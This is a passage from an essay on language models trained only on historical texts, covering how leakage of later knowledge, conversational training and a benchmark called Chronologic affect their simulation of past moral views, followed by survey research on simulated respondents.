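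For comparison, Liu tested another model, which has no known cutoff, and it produced a curve of similar shape. None of the tests on Lüshi-1840 itself would have detected the late notes and prefaces that the audit found, because average surprise is too coarse to show a small amount of contamination.

### Roosevelt in a model of 1930

Direct questions can reveal individual leaks that don't show up in an average. Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain 1,744 of their events and say when each took place. A present-day model graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed one required only the detail.

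| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict to relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict to relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 34.5% to 53.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, conversational version | 6.2% to 20.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| TimeCapsule | 0.0% to 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsule's lack of apparent leakage means little, because it recalls almost nothing from its own period either. This caution applies less strongly to TypewriterLM. If it recalled leaked events as readily as events it should know, 0.6 ÷ 20.3 would suggest that about 3 percent of the later events had left a usable trace. The true share could be lower if some answers were lucky guesses, or higher, since a model is less likely to recall something its training text mentions only once or twice.

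Talkie's makers found the best-known leak of later knowledge in the model. Asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. Roosevelt first won the presidency almost two years after Talkie's cutoff. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in the text of their launch post, but to the released model in a caption. The released model also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

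If a few later texts leak into the training data, they may spoil only a few questions in a forecasting study, but their effect on moral answers is harder to limit. A writer who mentions the division of Germany may also condemn Nazi racial doctrine, and that condemnation could influence the model's answer about eugenics in 1930. Testing the model's knowledge of dated events can't show whether this has happened.

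### Teaching the model to converse

Before post-training, a model given the question "Is it wrong to flog a sailor?" might add four more questions, as in an examination paper, rather than answer it. TimeCapsule and Lüshi-1840 have not been post-trained. Post-training them would require example conversations, but the period left none, and modern writers would bring modern attitudes to new ones. Even a small set of examples can change a model's behavior. Training on old bird names, for instance, made a present-day model respond as if it were in the nineteenth century.

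Skipping conversational training isn't a good option either, because much of what a period-trained model has learned is hard to retrieve without some training of this kind. Talkie's recall of events from before its cutoff, measured by the strict standard, rose from 2.9 percent to 34.5 percent after its makers trained it to converse.

Luo and colleagues chose the stricter method. They built each example answer from a passage in a document from before 1913, and a program threw out any answer that broke a rule about its words. If V(p) is the set of words in passage *p*, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou", then

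every word of the answer must belong to V(p) or A.

The program allows for different word endings and scanning errors, but any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A present-day model, Claude Opus, wrote questions for a first set of 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for period answers, which produced 287,860 more question-and-answer pairs. They also added thirty dialogues to train the model on longer exchanges, half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 and the rest from sources such as catechisms and Dickens.

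The rule keeps out modern words, but it can't guarantee period opinions. Suppose a passage reads "No magistrate will punish a husband who corrects his wife". An answer saying that a magistrate will punish such a husband reverses the meaning using only permitted words. Present-day models also judged which examples were good enough to keep. If a judging model marked down a coherent defence of flogging because of its content, the remaining examples would be gentler than their source documents. Luo and colleagues did not test for this.

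Talkie's makers relied more on present-day models. They first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals and other period reference books. Talkie then wrote replies to a wide range of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well the replies followed instructions, and further training made the preferred ones more likely. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that training on an AI judge's feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After that training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote listicles, the numbered lists common on popular websites.

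A change in moral tone might be harder to notice than a habit of writing lists. Suppose a user asks Talkie whether a servant may leave a harsh master before the agreed year is up. One reply says no and quotes Scripture on obedience, while another weighs both sides and recommends a kind word. A judge that rewards helpful answers might score the second higher because it resembles a good chatbot reply. After thousands of such choices, Talkie could sound more moderate than the writers it learned from, without having learned any opinion from after 1930. This is a conjecture, and the launch post reports no test of it.

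Researchers could fairly easily test whether conversational training shifts a period model towards modern moral views, because Talkie and TypewriterLM are each available in versions from before and after that training. They could give both versions a period letter, cut off just before it approves or condemns some practice, and compare the probabilities of the two endings. If the chat version consistently gives the modern view a higher probability than the earlier version does, users should distrust its verdicts. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own period-trained models as judges, which would remove the modern judge but might reinforce the period-trained model's existing biases.

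Safety training could alter a model's moral verdicts more directly. Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to future public releases to reduce harmful output. *TimeCapsule* argues for the opposite policy, which it calls "archival honesty", on the grounds that a model stripped of Victorian racism is useless for studying that racism. Both concerns are reasonable, and developers could address them by releasing a guarded version for the public and an unguarded one for researchers, as long as they label each clearly.

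### The claim about period judgments

Göttlich and colleagues write in an essay that models with a strict cutoff "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments". If true, this is the best reason for a historian of morals to use Ranke-4B instead of a commercial chatbot. The essay gives no results to support the claim, and refers readers to a public project page where the team promised to add details and findings over time.

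Sample answers on the project page, including one about homosexual men, can show that the model is able to sound like its period, but not how often it does so or whether a well-prompted present-day model would do worse. Göttlich has also said that the team checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and not later ones, but this is evidence about its factual knowledge rather than its moral outlook. Testing whether it simulates that outlook more reliably than a present-day model would require asking both the same moral questions and comparing their answers with an independent record of how people at the time answered. Ranke-4B would suit such a test because its versions with cutoffs of 1939 and 1946 reach into the years of early opinion polling.

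Two studies offer indirect evidence that makes it plausible that training a model only on period texts would help it simulate the period's moral outlook, though neither measured moral judgments. Fittschen and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch were better than fine-tuned ones at excluding later word meanings. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of historical perspectives may require pretraining on period prose.

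*TimeCapsule*, by Grigorian and Yaghoobian, comes closer to examining values. It maps fifty words connected with empire and civilisation according to how the model represents them. In TimeCapsule, "progress" lay near "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while in BERT, a widely used modern model, it lay near "improvement" and "machine". The contrast fits what historians know of Victorian imperialism, but the training text may not fully explain it, because the two models also differ in design and flattening such a map into two dimensions can distort distances. Nor does nearness show approval, since a Victorian critic who wrote that conquest was no progress would also have brought the two words together.

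### One cutoff, many dates

Even a model without any leaks of later text would reflect a range of dates rather than one moment. Talkie's texts have a cutoff of 1930 but do not all date from that year, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) notes in summarising an essay by Breen. TypewriterLM's answers show the same mixture. When Luo and colleagues asked it to define various words, it described a "train" as cars drawn by a locomotive but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and it explained "matches" without mentioning the kind that light fires.

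Moral opinions could be mixed in the same way. English gentlemen still fought duels in the 1820s, but the custom had almost died out by the 1850s. Suppose that half the text dates from before 1850, and that 60 percent of the earlier writers who discuss duelling excuse it, compared with 5 percent of the later ones. A model that ignored dates would generate text excusing duelling about 33 percent of the time, which is wrong for both periods and far too high for 1913.

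A defender of these models could reply that people in 1913 read old books too, but those readers generally knew which opinions had gone out of fashion. A model can learn something similar if its texts carry signs of their age, and a user can then ask for a particular year. Cleaning the texts may remove some of those signs. For example, Luo and colleagues deleted title-page imprint lines, which often give the year of publication. Reprints cause further confusion because a sermon from 1750 may have a title page dated 1905.

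Even texts from a single year would contain conflicting moral views. In 1913, suffragettes were burning empty houses to win votes for women, while a league of men and women was campaigning against women's suffrage. A model trained on texts from both sides has no view of its own until a prompt or its conversational training favours one. Ranke-4B's makers tuned it with an instruction to be "a person living in" the year of the cutoff, but the instruction doesn't specify what kind of person. Luo and colleagues more cautiously say that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

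Even if a model knows nothing of the future, its answers may not come from period reasoning. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave TimeCapsule the word "computer", it produced a passage about an enlarged right lung infiltrated with pus. They suggest that the model moved from computing to life-insurance statistics, then to disease. But about 7 percent of the model's training documents are medical, and a small model may simply have drifted into one of them. A historian who expects the past to be foreign could likewise mistake a weak model's error on a moral question for a Victorian idea.

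Training on a narrower span of years, as Fittschen and colleagues did, would help with dates, but each of their small models was trained on thousands of times less text than TypewriterLM. Researchers can at least check whether the date in a question changes a larger model's answer, for example by asking TypewriterLM whether a gentleman may refuse a duel in 1790 and again in 1880. The gentleman should worry about being called a coward in 1790 but find the challenge absurd in 1880.

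## Testing models against texts written at the time

A researcher who wants to check a model's simulation of moral views in 1880 needs views from 1880 to compare it with. In September 2026, Underwood and colleagues released Chronologic, a set of 866 questions built on such comparisons. The questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Nearly all the correct answers are passages from those texts, because nobody alive can reliably write as people did then.

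Earlier tests mostly checked whether models knew historical facts. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) turned a database of some 600 past societies into multiple-choice questions about whether each society had a given feature. The best of seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a record of results on the test, lists only those seven models. Newer models do far better on a different and probably easier test. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) gave eight models Poland's school-leaving history exam, and the top two scored about 96 percent, while human candidates averaged 44.1 percent. But a model could know all of this history and still be bad at speaking as people of the past would have.

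### Macaulay and Indian education

The Chronologic team started with a random selection of digitised books, then rejected well-known authors, whose words a commercial model might have memorised. To cover perspectives the selection had missed, they added work by women, a formerly enslaved man's account of his life, and books in English from publishers in India, Ireland, China and Japan. To check for memorisation, they removed obscure or invented names from 60 passages and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

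Every question comes with a description of the speaker and date. One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay was a British official whose Minute of 1835 urged the colonial government to fund teaching in English instead of Sanskrit and Arabic. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian, would have in a history published in 1922.

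In the authentic answer, Basu gives the credit to Indians and points out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his Minute. One of the wrong answers, or distractors, comes from the report of a commission that the colonial government appointed in 1882, and it states that Macaulay's advocacy decided the matter in favour of English. That answer is equally authentic and would suit the same question if the speaker were a commission member.

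The disagreement is partly moral, since it concerns who deserves credit. In these passages, Basu and the commission both treat Western education as worth taking credit for. A present-day critic of empire might call it an imposition that taught Indians to despise their own learning. Some Indians, including Gandhi, said similar things at the time, so a model that attributed this view to Basu would misrepresent him but would not necessarily be anachronistic.

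The questions fall into three groups. In 359, the model fills a gap in a passage. In another 273, it generates a short passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and include 62 designed to catch hindsight. For example, a radio hobbyist's textbook of 1924 could not have described the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information".

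### The probability of an authentic answer

If researchers can read a model's probabilities, they can score it without asking it to write an answer. For each possible answer, they calculate the average log probability per token, given the speaker and the question. Like bits per byte, this average adjusts for differences in length. The model gets the Macaulay question right if Basu's passage has a higher average than every distractor.

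Historians could learn a good deal about a moral outlook from a model that did this well. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a conduct book of 1910, such as that a young woman should not dine alone with a man, and measuring how the probability the model assigns to it changes with the date, country or genre. Novels may already have treated such dinners as normal while conduct books condemned them. A model with accurate probabilities could show that difference, and with it some of the range of opinion in published writing.

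These are the percentages of questions on which several models gave the authentic answer the highest probability:

| Model | Fill-in | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before conversational training | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie, conversational version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
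| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |

Talkie led in every category. Its lead over the web-trained twin is the most informative because the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training, according to the makers' page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, so the difference between them comes largely from their training text.

Much of that difference may be due to style. On the fill-in questions, several modern models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, because they assigned a lower probability to authentic period prose than to modern-sounding distractors. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on 119 period books raised its fill-in score from 8.6 to 36.2 percent but did not improve its knowledge. On the generation questions, which depend most on who is speaking, Talkie scored only 24.9 percent. This is weak evidence that it can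 tell a nationalist's opinion from a colonial official's, and Underwood and colleagues say that no model yet scores well enough to support the conduct-book experiment.

The table also gives some evidence about the worry that conversational training pulls a period-trained model towards modern attitudes. Talkie knew much less after that training, but its score on the generation questions hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because perhaps few of those questions concern morals, and the score is so close to guessing that a change might not show.

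### Comparing free answers with authentic ones

The second method lets a model write its own answer, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities are hard to measure. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with an authentic one, without labels showing which is which, and the model passes if its answer is judged at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all of the generation group, need a graded scale because an answer can be partly right.

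One of these comes from an American army engineer's discussion of coastal forts in 1861. It asks whether rifled guns, which were more accurate, would replace the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns. The team had two authentic passages and four distractors. Claude Sonnet 5 compared them in pairs and chose the one that better fitted the context, guided by a list of reasons for rejecting an answer. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, then gave each answer a strength θ such that

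P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

The authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 had a strength of 1.34, so under the formula the weaker authentic passage should beat it only slightly more than half the time. A real 1873 passage about guns scored −2.33, partly because it used British terms.

GPT-4o's answer recommended keeping both kinds of gun "until rifled technology matures further". It lost to the two strongest distractors and received a strength of −1.65. The judge recorded no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues think the phrase probably broke a rule against showing too much knowledge of the future. In 1861 an engineer could hope that rifled guns would improve, but GPT-4o wrote as though the outcome were certain. A simulated suffragist or opponent of slavery could show the same misplaced confidence without mentioning any later event.

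A further formula turns strengths into scores from 0 to 100. If Δ is an answer's strength minus the average strength of the authentic answers, then

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bΔ))

The team estimated *b* from authentic answers and distractors whose quality they already knew, and set *a* so that an answer equal to the authentic average scores 90. They chose 90 so that these scores would be comparable with the rest of the test. Without that choice, authentic answers would have scored between 33 and 65. GPT-4o's answer was about 4.5 below the authentic average and scored 15.9. Because the scale depends on this choice, a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of a model's answers are faithful.

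To check the AI judge, the team showed each of 90 pairs of answers to two human readers. The readers agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time and with the automated ranking 68.9 percent of the time. The judge therefore predicts a reader's preference about as well as another reader does, although readers often disagree. When two models' generation scores differ by ten points, a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55 percent of the time. Differences of less than 11 points could be due to chance.

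Separate software estimates the date of each answer from its style. The team regards style as more than decoration. An 1888 medical textbook says that the "real cause" of blood flow is the stroke of the heart's ventricles, while a modern model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". Only the older phrase implies a single cause. Moral language can carry similar assumptions, for example about whether drink is the cause of a family's poverty or one factor among several.

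| Model | Fill-in | Generation | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong speaker | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period texts | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
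| Talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |

The commercial models are far ahead on the generation questions, where GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and Talkie 32.9. Talkie's small lead over GPT-4o could be chance. On the fill-in questions, the same version of Talkie chose the authentic answer 37.4 percent of the time when the team measured its probabilities, but scored only 6.3 when it had to write the missing words. Talkie seems to struggle with the instructions, so its written answers probably understate what it learned from period texts.

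Talkie is also only moderately good at sounding like a particular decade. On average, its answers seem about thirteen years too late, perhaps because more of its training text comes from the later decades. When Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, without giving any date, the median answer was around 1860. One reply to another question named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor.

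In another experiment, the team shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 answered each question as the wrong speaker. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that it uses the description rather than answering every question in the same vaguely historical voice. Still, 54.3 is well above Talkie's score with the right speakers. Some questions contain other clues, such as a description of a character in a novel, and the judge may give partial credit to a good period answer from the wrong person. If so, a model could score fairly high without much grasp of how a Quaker's morals differed from a planter's.

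### The faults that remain

On the generation questions, the best models score about 18 points below authentic writing. Underwood and colleagues conclude that readers can still recognise the output as pastiche. If the rule for comparing two models also applies when one of the answers is authentic, a reader would prefer the authentic one about 59 percent of the time.

The recent models also exaggerate how differently people spoke in the past. When they write dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where the context doesn't call for it, a fault critics call "Wardour Street" English, after a London street once known for imitation antiques. This is mostly a nuisance, but the models also exaggerate the piety of the women in these novels, which distorts the period's moral outlook. Many Victorian women were devout, but novelists of the time also wrote about women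 who were bored by sermons or used religion to get their way. A student who read only the models' version would mistake the period's ideal of a woman for a description of real women.

A subtler fault appears in a question about the fate of the soul after death, which the model must answer as a contributor to *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious periodical, would have in 1903. In the authentic answer, the personality withdraws into the germ from which the body grew, and another body may grow from it. A distractor written by a language model begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and describes reincarnation consistently with the movement's teaching. But a believer writing for other believers would have stated the doctrine without attributing it. A simulated mill owner makes the same mistake if he explains what men of his class think about child labour instead of defending his own factory.

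### Ignorance of the future or control over hindsight

In 2025 Underwood and colleagues tentatively favoured training models on period prose to simulate the past reliably. After these results, they think the first plausible historical chatbots may instead come from models that have information about later events and review their own errors. Others still think a faithful simulation requires a model without that information.

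Göttlich and colleagues argue for keeping a model ignorant of later events because of a "curse of knowledge", which prevents a modern model from reasoning about an uncertain future as people at the time did. *TimeCapsule* describes its model as "confined" within the Victorian period, whereas a commercial model would only mimic the period. Breen likewise writes that a commercial model told to act like Lincoln "remains a 2026 chatbot". The strongest reason for this view is that hindsight can affect an answer in ways that are hard to notice, as it did with the rifled guns. A self-correcting model has to detect each effect of its later knowledge, while a model that never learned how a dispute ended has nothing to suppress. The self-correcting model also checks its drafts against its own idea of the period, and if that idea is a caricature, it may "correct" a believable Victorian woman by making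 her more pious.

Models trained on later texts can also lose the period's outlook in long conversations. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that models often slip back to present-day assumptions over several exchanges unless the user keeps restating the date, and that larger models do no better. Chronologic uses single questions, so it cannot detect this problem. A teacher would probably notice it if a class questioned a simulated magistrate for half an hour.

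However, keeping later events out of a model's training doesn't tie it to a particular time in the past. Talkie lacks information about most of what happened after 1930, but it doesn't consistently treat either 1860 or 1920 as the present. Historians also have to manage hindsight, since they know how events turned out, and Gadamer argued that people always understand the past from a present standpoint. A period-trained model also has to lose some of its isolation from the present before it can talk to modern users.

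The main evidence for self-correction comes from answers that scored below half marks. The team showed each model its own low-scoring answers, each paired with an authentic one, and asked it to choose between them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, rejected their own answers 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In an informal experiment, Claude Opus 5 examined four sentences mentioning sleeves, two of them from an American ladies' magazine of 1871. It correctly picked out a sentence written by a language model because the sentence named no fabric or style of sleeve and ended by praising a "graceful effect". It explained that real fashion columns described what readers should ask for. It also used the names of garments and fabrics to identify a real sentence that was British and too early to have come from the magazine.

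These results show that the models can recognise a poor imitation, but correcting one is harder. In the main experiment, the models could compare the imitation with the authentic answer, but a researcher who asks for an opinion that nobody recorded has no authentic answer to give them. Reasoning models can criticise a draft before they reply, yet the best of them scored only 71.7. A direct test of self-correction would have a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, then score both versions.

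Based on these scores, the best choice for someone who wants a single plausible answer today is a recent commercial model given a specific speaker and date. The scores can't show whether knowledge of the future helps or harms the simulation, because GPT-5.6 and Talkie differ in many other ways, including how well they follow instructions. Talkie and its web-trained twin would make a fairer comparison if both received the same conversational training and then wrote free answers. A period-trained model on the scale of the newest commercial ones is unlikely soon. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT.

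### No separate score for morals

Chronologic doesn't separately report how well models simulate moral views. Some of its questions involve moral judgment, such as what a Quaker periodical might have said about the treatment of Native Americans in the 1860s, or what a liberal British politician might have said about the "necessaries of life" in the early 1840s. Others are about grammar, verse or, in one case, the force needed to move part of a lathe. GPT-5.6's score of 71.7 is an average over artillery, fashion, religion and many other subjects, so the model could do considerably worse on questions about slavery or the duties of wives.

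Some evidence suggests that the overall score can hide a wrong verdict. Some distractors reverse the claim in the authentic answer. On graded questions with such a distractor, the judge preferred it to the model's own answer 44 percent of the time. Many of the models' answers may also have had the wrong verdict, or the judge may have preferred the reversed answer because the rest of its wording came from the period. Measured by probability, reversed answers beat the authentic ones only 17 percent of the time. This lower figure may partly reflect awkward wording, since reversing a sentence often makes it awkward, and awkward sentences are improbable whatever their moral content.

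The AI judges could also share the models' caricatures, since they too learned mostly from modern text. The team reduced this risk by writing rejection rules for each question and showing the judges an authentic answer. But both judges were Claude models, so the team would need a different judge to evaluate Anthropic's models fairly.

The test covers only English, and about two-thirds of its questions concern the years after 1880. Because it relies on published writing, even a high score could not support a claim about what most people believed. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* puts claims of that kind at the top level of its ladder.

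The free-answer scores also do not measure disagreement. About nine in ten questions have only one authentic answer, and a model needs only one suitable reply to do well. It could answer every question as the most typical Quaker or mill owner would and never express a dissenting view. To test moral outlook, researchers would have to ask a model the same question many times, score its verdicts separately from its prose, and compare the range of its replies with a record of how a whole population answered. No such record exists for most of the years from 1831 to 1930, but researchers who simulate living people can collect one.

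## What surveys of living people show about simulated respondents

Researchers who simulate living people can put the same question to a model and to the people it imitates. In a method called silicon sampling, a model prompted with personas replaces a sample of respondents. Suppose a researcher wants to know what Americans think of letting a doctor help a dying patient end his life. She starts with a survey that asked real people this question and recorded each participant's age, sex, race, education, religion and party. She writes a persona for each participant, such as "You are a 58-year-old Catholic woman from Ohio who usually votes Democratic". She then asks the model the question once per persona and compares the totals with those from the survey.

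The simulated share of approval is

P(approve) = Σ P(persona) × P(approve | persona)

where the sum runs over all the personas. The first factor comes from the real survey, so elderly Catholics get their proper share of the sample even if they write little online. The second factor comes from the model. If the model is wrong about elderly Catholics, asking it about the right number of them doesn't help. Weighting simulated laundresses by the number of real ones fails for the same reason.

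### Four criteria of fidelity

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Lisa Argyle and colleagues with coining the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. Argyle's team gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the backgrounds of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. On average, the model gave a persona a 39.1 percent chance of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, and 40.4 percent of the real participants had voted for him. For the 2020 election, which took place after the model's training text ended, the average for Donald Trump was 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent among real participants. These are good results, but the personas stated each voter's party and ideology, which makes a vote fairly easy to guess, and historians seldom know as much about an ordinary person in 1820.

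Argyle and colleagues use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how closely a model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in human groups. They propose four criteria for it, and researchers could check some of them in simulations of people who have died.

| Criterion | What it requires | Could researchers check it for 1820? |
|---|---|---|
| Social science Turing test | Readers can't tell simulated answers from human ones | Yes, for people who left writing |
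| Backward continuity | Readers can infer the persona from the answer | Yes, but they may only be recognising a stereotype |
| Forward continuity | The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content | Yes |
| Pattern correspondence | Ideas, background and behaviour go together as they do in human data | Rarely |

Pattern correspondence matters most for research on moral outlooks, but testing it requires records of many individuals. English poll books are among the few that exist. Until the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, printers published these lists of how each elector had voted, often with his occupation. A historian could check whether simulated shoemakers and attorneys split between the candidates as the real ones did. But women and most labouring men had no vote, and a vote is weak evidence of what a shoemaker thought about debt or flogging.

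### Why a correct average is not enough

Suppose half of a population strongly approves of assisted dying and the other half strongly disapproves. On a scale from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), the average answer is 3. A simulation in which every persona answers 3 ("neither approve nor disapprove") matches the average, although nobody in the population gave that answer.

The earth-mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, detects the error. It measures how many steps answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If F(k) is the share of real answers at or below *k*, and G(k) the share of simulated ones, then

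W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, real answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G, simulated answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 2, so answers have to move two steps on average, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 4. A second simulation with 60 percent strong approvers and 40 percent strong disapprovers would have the wrong average, 3.4, but a distance of only 0.4. A historian should much prefer this second simulation, because it shows a society in conflict rather than an indifferent one.

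The way a researcher questions a model can affect how varied its answers are. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two methods on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. When GPT-4o-mini answered twenty times as a member of some group, such as conservative white women, its answers were much too uniform. When it was asked once for the percentage of the group that would choose each option, the spread was about right, and the distribution was closer to the real one than the first method's in 77 percent of 1,680 comparisons.

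A historian could similarly ask a present-day model what percentage of London shopkeepers approved of imprisonment for debt in 1820, but the answer would be a modern estimate without any of the shopkeepers' reasons or concepts. A period-trained model could hardly make such an estimate, because its training texts contain almost no poll results.

### Too little variation, and a way to measure caricature

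The best-known early warning about silicon sampling is *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024). They had ChatGPT 3.5 answer thirty times as each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020, rating groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For all eleven groups they could compare, such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party, the simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one.

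The simulated answers varied too little, however, and made partisans look more hostile to each other than they were. A researcher who relied on the simulated data when planning a study would recruit 16 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in partisan hostility since 2012, while the real data implied that 129 were needed.

Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how much each trait, such as age or income, shifted people's ratings, holding the other traits constant. The simulated and real data gave significantly different estimates in 48 percent of cases, and in about a third of those the effect ran in the opposite direction. A historian who used such a simulation to compare the morals of young and old, or rich and poor, could easily get the direction of a difference wrong.

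Results also depended on the prompt and the date. Leaving out the personas' politics greatly increased the errors about political groups. When the team ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, before and after a model update, a rating of 20 in April corresponded on average to about 34 in July, while a rating of 80 hardly changed. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the 43 models it tested tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A", and that their replies were close to random once the researchers shuffled the options.

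Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, worked out a way to measure caricature in GPT-4's answers. They had the model write 100 online comments on a topic as a particular persona, 100 on the same topic as simply "a person", and 100 as the persona with no topic given. They first trained a classifier to distinguish the persona's comments on the topic from the ordinary person's. If it couldn't, there was nothing to exaggerate. Otherwise they placed all the comments on a line between words typical of the topic and words typical of the persona, and calculated

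exaggeration = (s − t) ÷ (p − t)

where *s* is the average position of the persona's comments on the topic, *t* that of the ordinary person's comments, and *p* that of the persona's comments on nothing in particular. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic like anybody else, and a score of 1 means that it talks only about being who it is. On the subject of computers and electronics, for example, simulated nonbinary people wrote mainly about identity. In the online comments, scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones.

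The method compares a model's output only with its own other output, so historians could use it without any record of real answers. A simulated Quaker of 1840 who answers a question about railway fares with a speech on peace and plain dress would score near 1. The score doesn't measure whether real Quakers brought religion into such conversations. It also misses some stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulated women scored low, although some wrote happily about their new vacuum cleaners.

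### Outsiders' views and machine bias

A model may describe a group as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, then checked which set four models' answers resembled more. When the models answered questions about life in America and politics as a nonbinary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border.

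Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors. A phrase like "a blind man" appears mostly in writing about blind people, often by sighted people. Using a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of actual group members. The explanation applies at least as strongly to a period-trained model asked to speak as a laundress.

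For nearly every group, the four models' answers also varied less than those of the group's real members. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, produced gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training, which rewards the more probable text.

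This second explanation seems weaker, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the range of opinion in its texts. If 70 percent of writers approve of a practice, a model that gives approval a probability of 70 percent has an average training loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. A model that gives approval a probability of 99 percent has a higher loss, 1.39. All four models had also been through some post-training, which is a likelier cause of much of the flattening. If post-training is the cause, versions of Talkie and TypewriterLM from before their conversational training may show more of the disagreement in their training texts than the versions people chat with.

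Boelaert and colleagues, in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), found that the models' answers on each topic varied little and were strongly biased, but the direction of the bias changed from topic to topic with no apparent pattern. They call this "machine bias". It is harder to correct than the consistent social bias that many critics of silicon sampling expected, for instance towards the opinions of educated liberals, which a researcher could measure once and subtract. Knowing that a model overstates support for the death penalty would not help a researcher estimate its error on divorce. Similarly, a historian who has checked a simulation against the petitions on the slave trade would have no basis for correcting its answers about wife sales.

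### The newest models

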